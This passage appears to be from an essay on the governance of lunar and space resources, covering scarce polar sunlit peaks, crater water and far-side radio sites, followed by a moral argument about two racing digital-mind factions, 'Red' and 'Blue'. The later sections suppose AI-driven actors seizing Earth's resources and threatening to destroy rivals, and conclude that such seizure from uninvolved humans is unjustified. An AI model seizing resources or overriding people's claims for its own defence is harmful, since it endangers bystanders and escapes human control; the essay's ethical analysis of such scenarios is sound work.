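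A United Nations working group is discussing principles for space resources. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) describes the governance of lunar resources as still undeveloped, and predicts that the group will clarify what it can borrow from the rules for Antarctica and the deep seabed. States have banned mining in Antarctica, but an international authority licenses it on the seabed. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty and reduce the risk of conflict over resources and of unsafe AI development in pursuit of them. The treaty binds states, which must supervise their own companies, but it has no procedure for an AI system that answers to no state.

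### Crowding on the Moon

These questions are already practical on the Moon. It has 38 million square kilometres of surface, but Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan (2021), in *Concentrated Lunar Resources*, find that there are typically fewer than ten important sites of each kind, each a few kilometres across.

The best known are the Peaks of Eternal Light, high ground near the Moon's poles where the Sun almost never sets. They offer nearly continuous solar power but cover only a few square kilometres. The Sun also stays low there, so equipment casts long shadows. When the Sun is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a panel 10 metres high on level ground casts a shadow about 380 metres long. Over a month, that shadow circles the panel and crosses almost half a square kilometre. A handful of users could therefore block one another's sunlight, even though the Moon's surface is nearly four times the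 size of Europe.

Dark craters nearby may contain up to a billion tonnes of water, though this estimate is very uncertain. Elvis and colleagues calculate that this much water could supply a city of a million people for a thousand years with very efficient recycling, but it is only about a thirty-fifth of what the Hoover Dam holds back. On the Moon's far side, which is shielded from Earth's radio noise, only six areas are large and smooth enough for the biggest radio telescope cosmologists would like. One of them has an unusually high concentration of helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, and mining there would make the area useless for radio astronomy.

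*The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016) calls the idea that occupying one part of the Moon leaves just as much for everyone else a convenient fiction. The idea applies Locke's argument about land in America to a place where nobody lives. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes how the Moon's south pole has become a focus of competition between the United States and China, partly because arriving first can bring influence over later access. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, nobody can own a peak, but whoever puts equipment there first may be able to hold the peak without claiming the ground.

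This scarcity depends on technology. Elvis and colleagues think kilometre-high solar towers may be feasible in the Moon's low gravity, and these could reach constant sunlight from many more places. Power stations orbiting the Sun would not need the peaks. But a latecomer who is short of power this decade can't use either, just as the stranded group on Waldron's plain can't use a waterhole beyond walking distance.

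### Can a racer plead need?

Suppose that Red spares the Earth, falls behind Blue, and has good reason to think that Blue will destroy Red. Red's members have plenty of energy to live on, but they might say that they also need the Earth's resources to defend themselves. If they were right, the scarcity premise would be true despite enormous abundance.

How much they need depends on whether attacking or defending is easier. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that when two stars with Dyson swarms fight, the defender needs only a fifth of the energy that the attacker uses. The defender can see damage and repair it at once, while an attacker 100 light-years away must wait a century to learn whether a strike worked. If the same ratio applied to Red and Blue, Red would be safe with anything over a sixth of the total, so a share of 0.40 would be ample. But the paper expects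 attackers to have the advantage early on, before anyone has built defences, and that is when the Earth would be most useful.

Even if the danger is real, Red and Blue create it together. Unlike the group that filled its own waterhole with sand, Red can't end the shortage by behaving better, because Blue would still be a threat. Red therefore has a strong claim that Blue should stop threatening it and accept an agreement that would leave both better off, but a much weaker claim against people who threaten nobody. If two men are racing cars through a town and each knows that the winner will shoot the loser, their fear is reasonable, but neither may drive through a crowd on the pavement to get ahead.

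Some humans would share responsibility for the danger. A government that built Blue to dominate its rivals could hardly complain as an innocent bystander if Red seized its launch sites, but a farmer in Malawi who had no part in the race could if Red seized her field.

Bystanders can still have duties to people in danger. Digital minds who had no say in Red's decisions and were about to come under attack would be much like refugees. Humans might owe them secure storage, or a place on the next rockets out of range, as long as helping did not make the Earth a target. But humans would not owe them the planet, because stripping it would kill people who need safety just as much.
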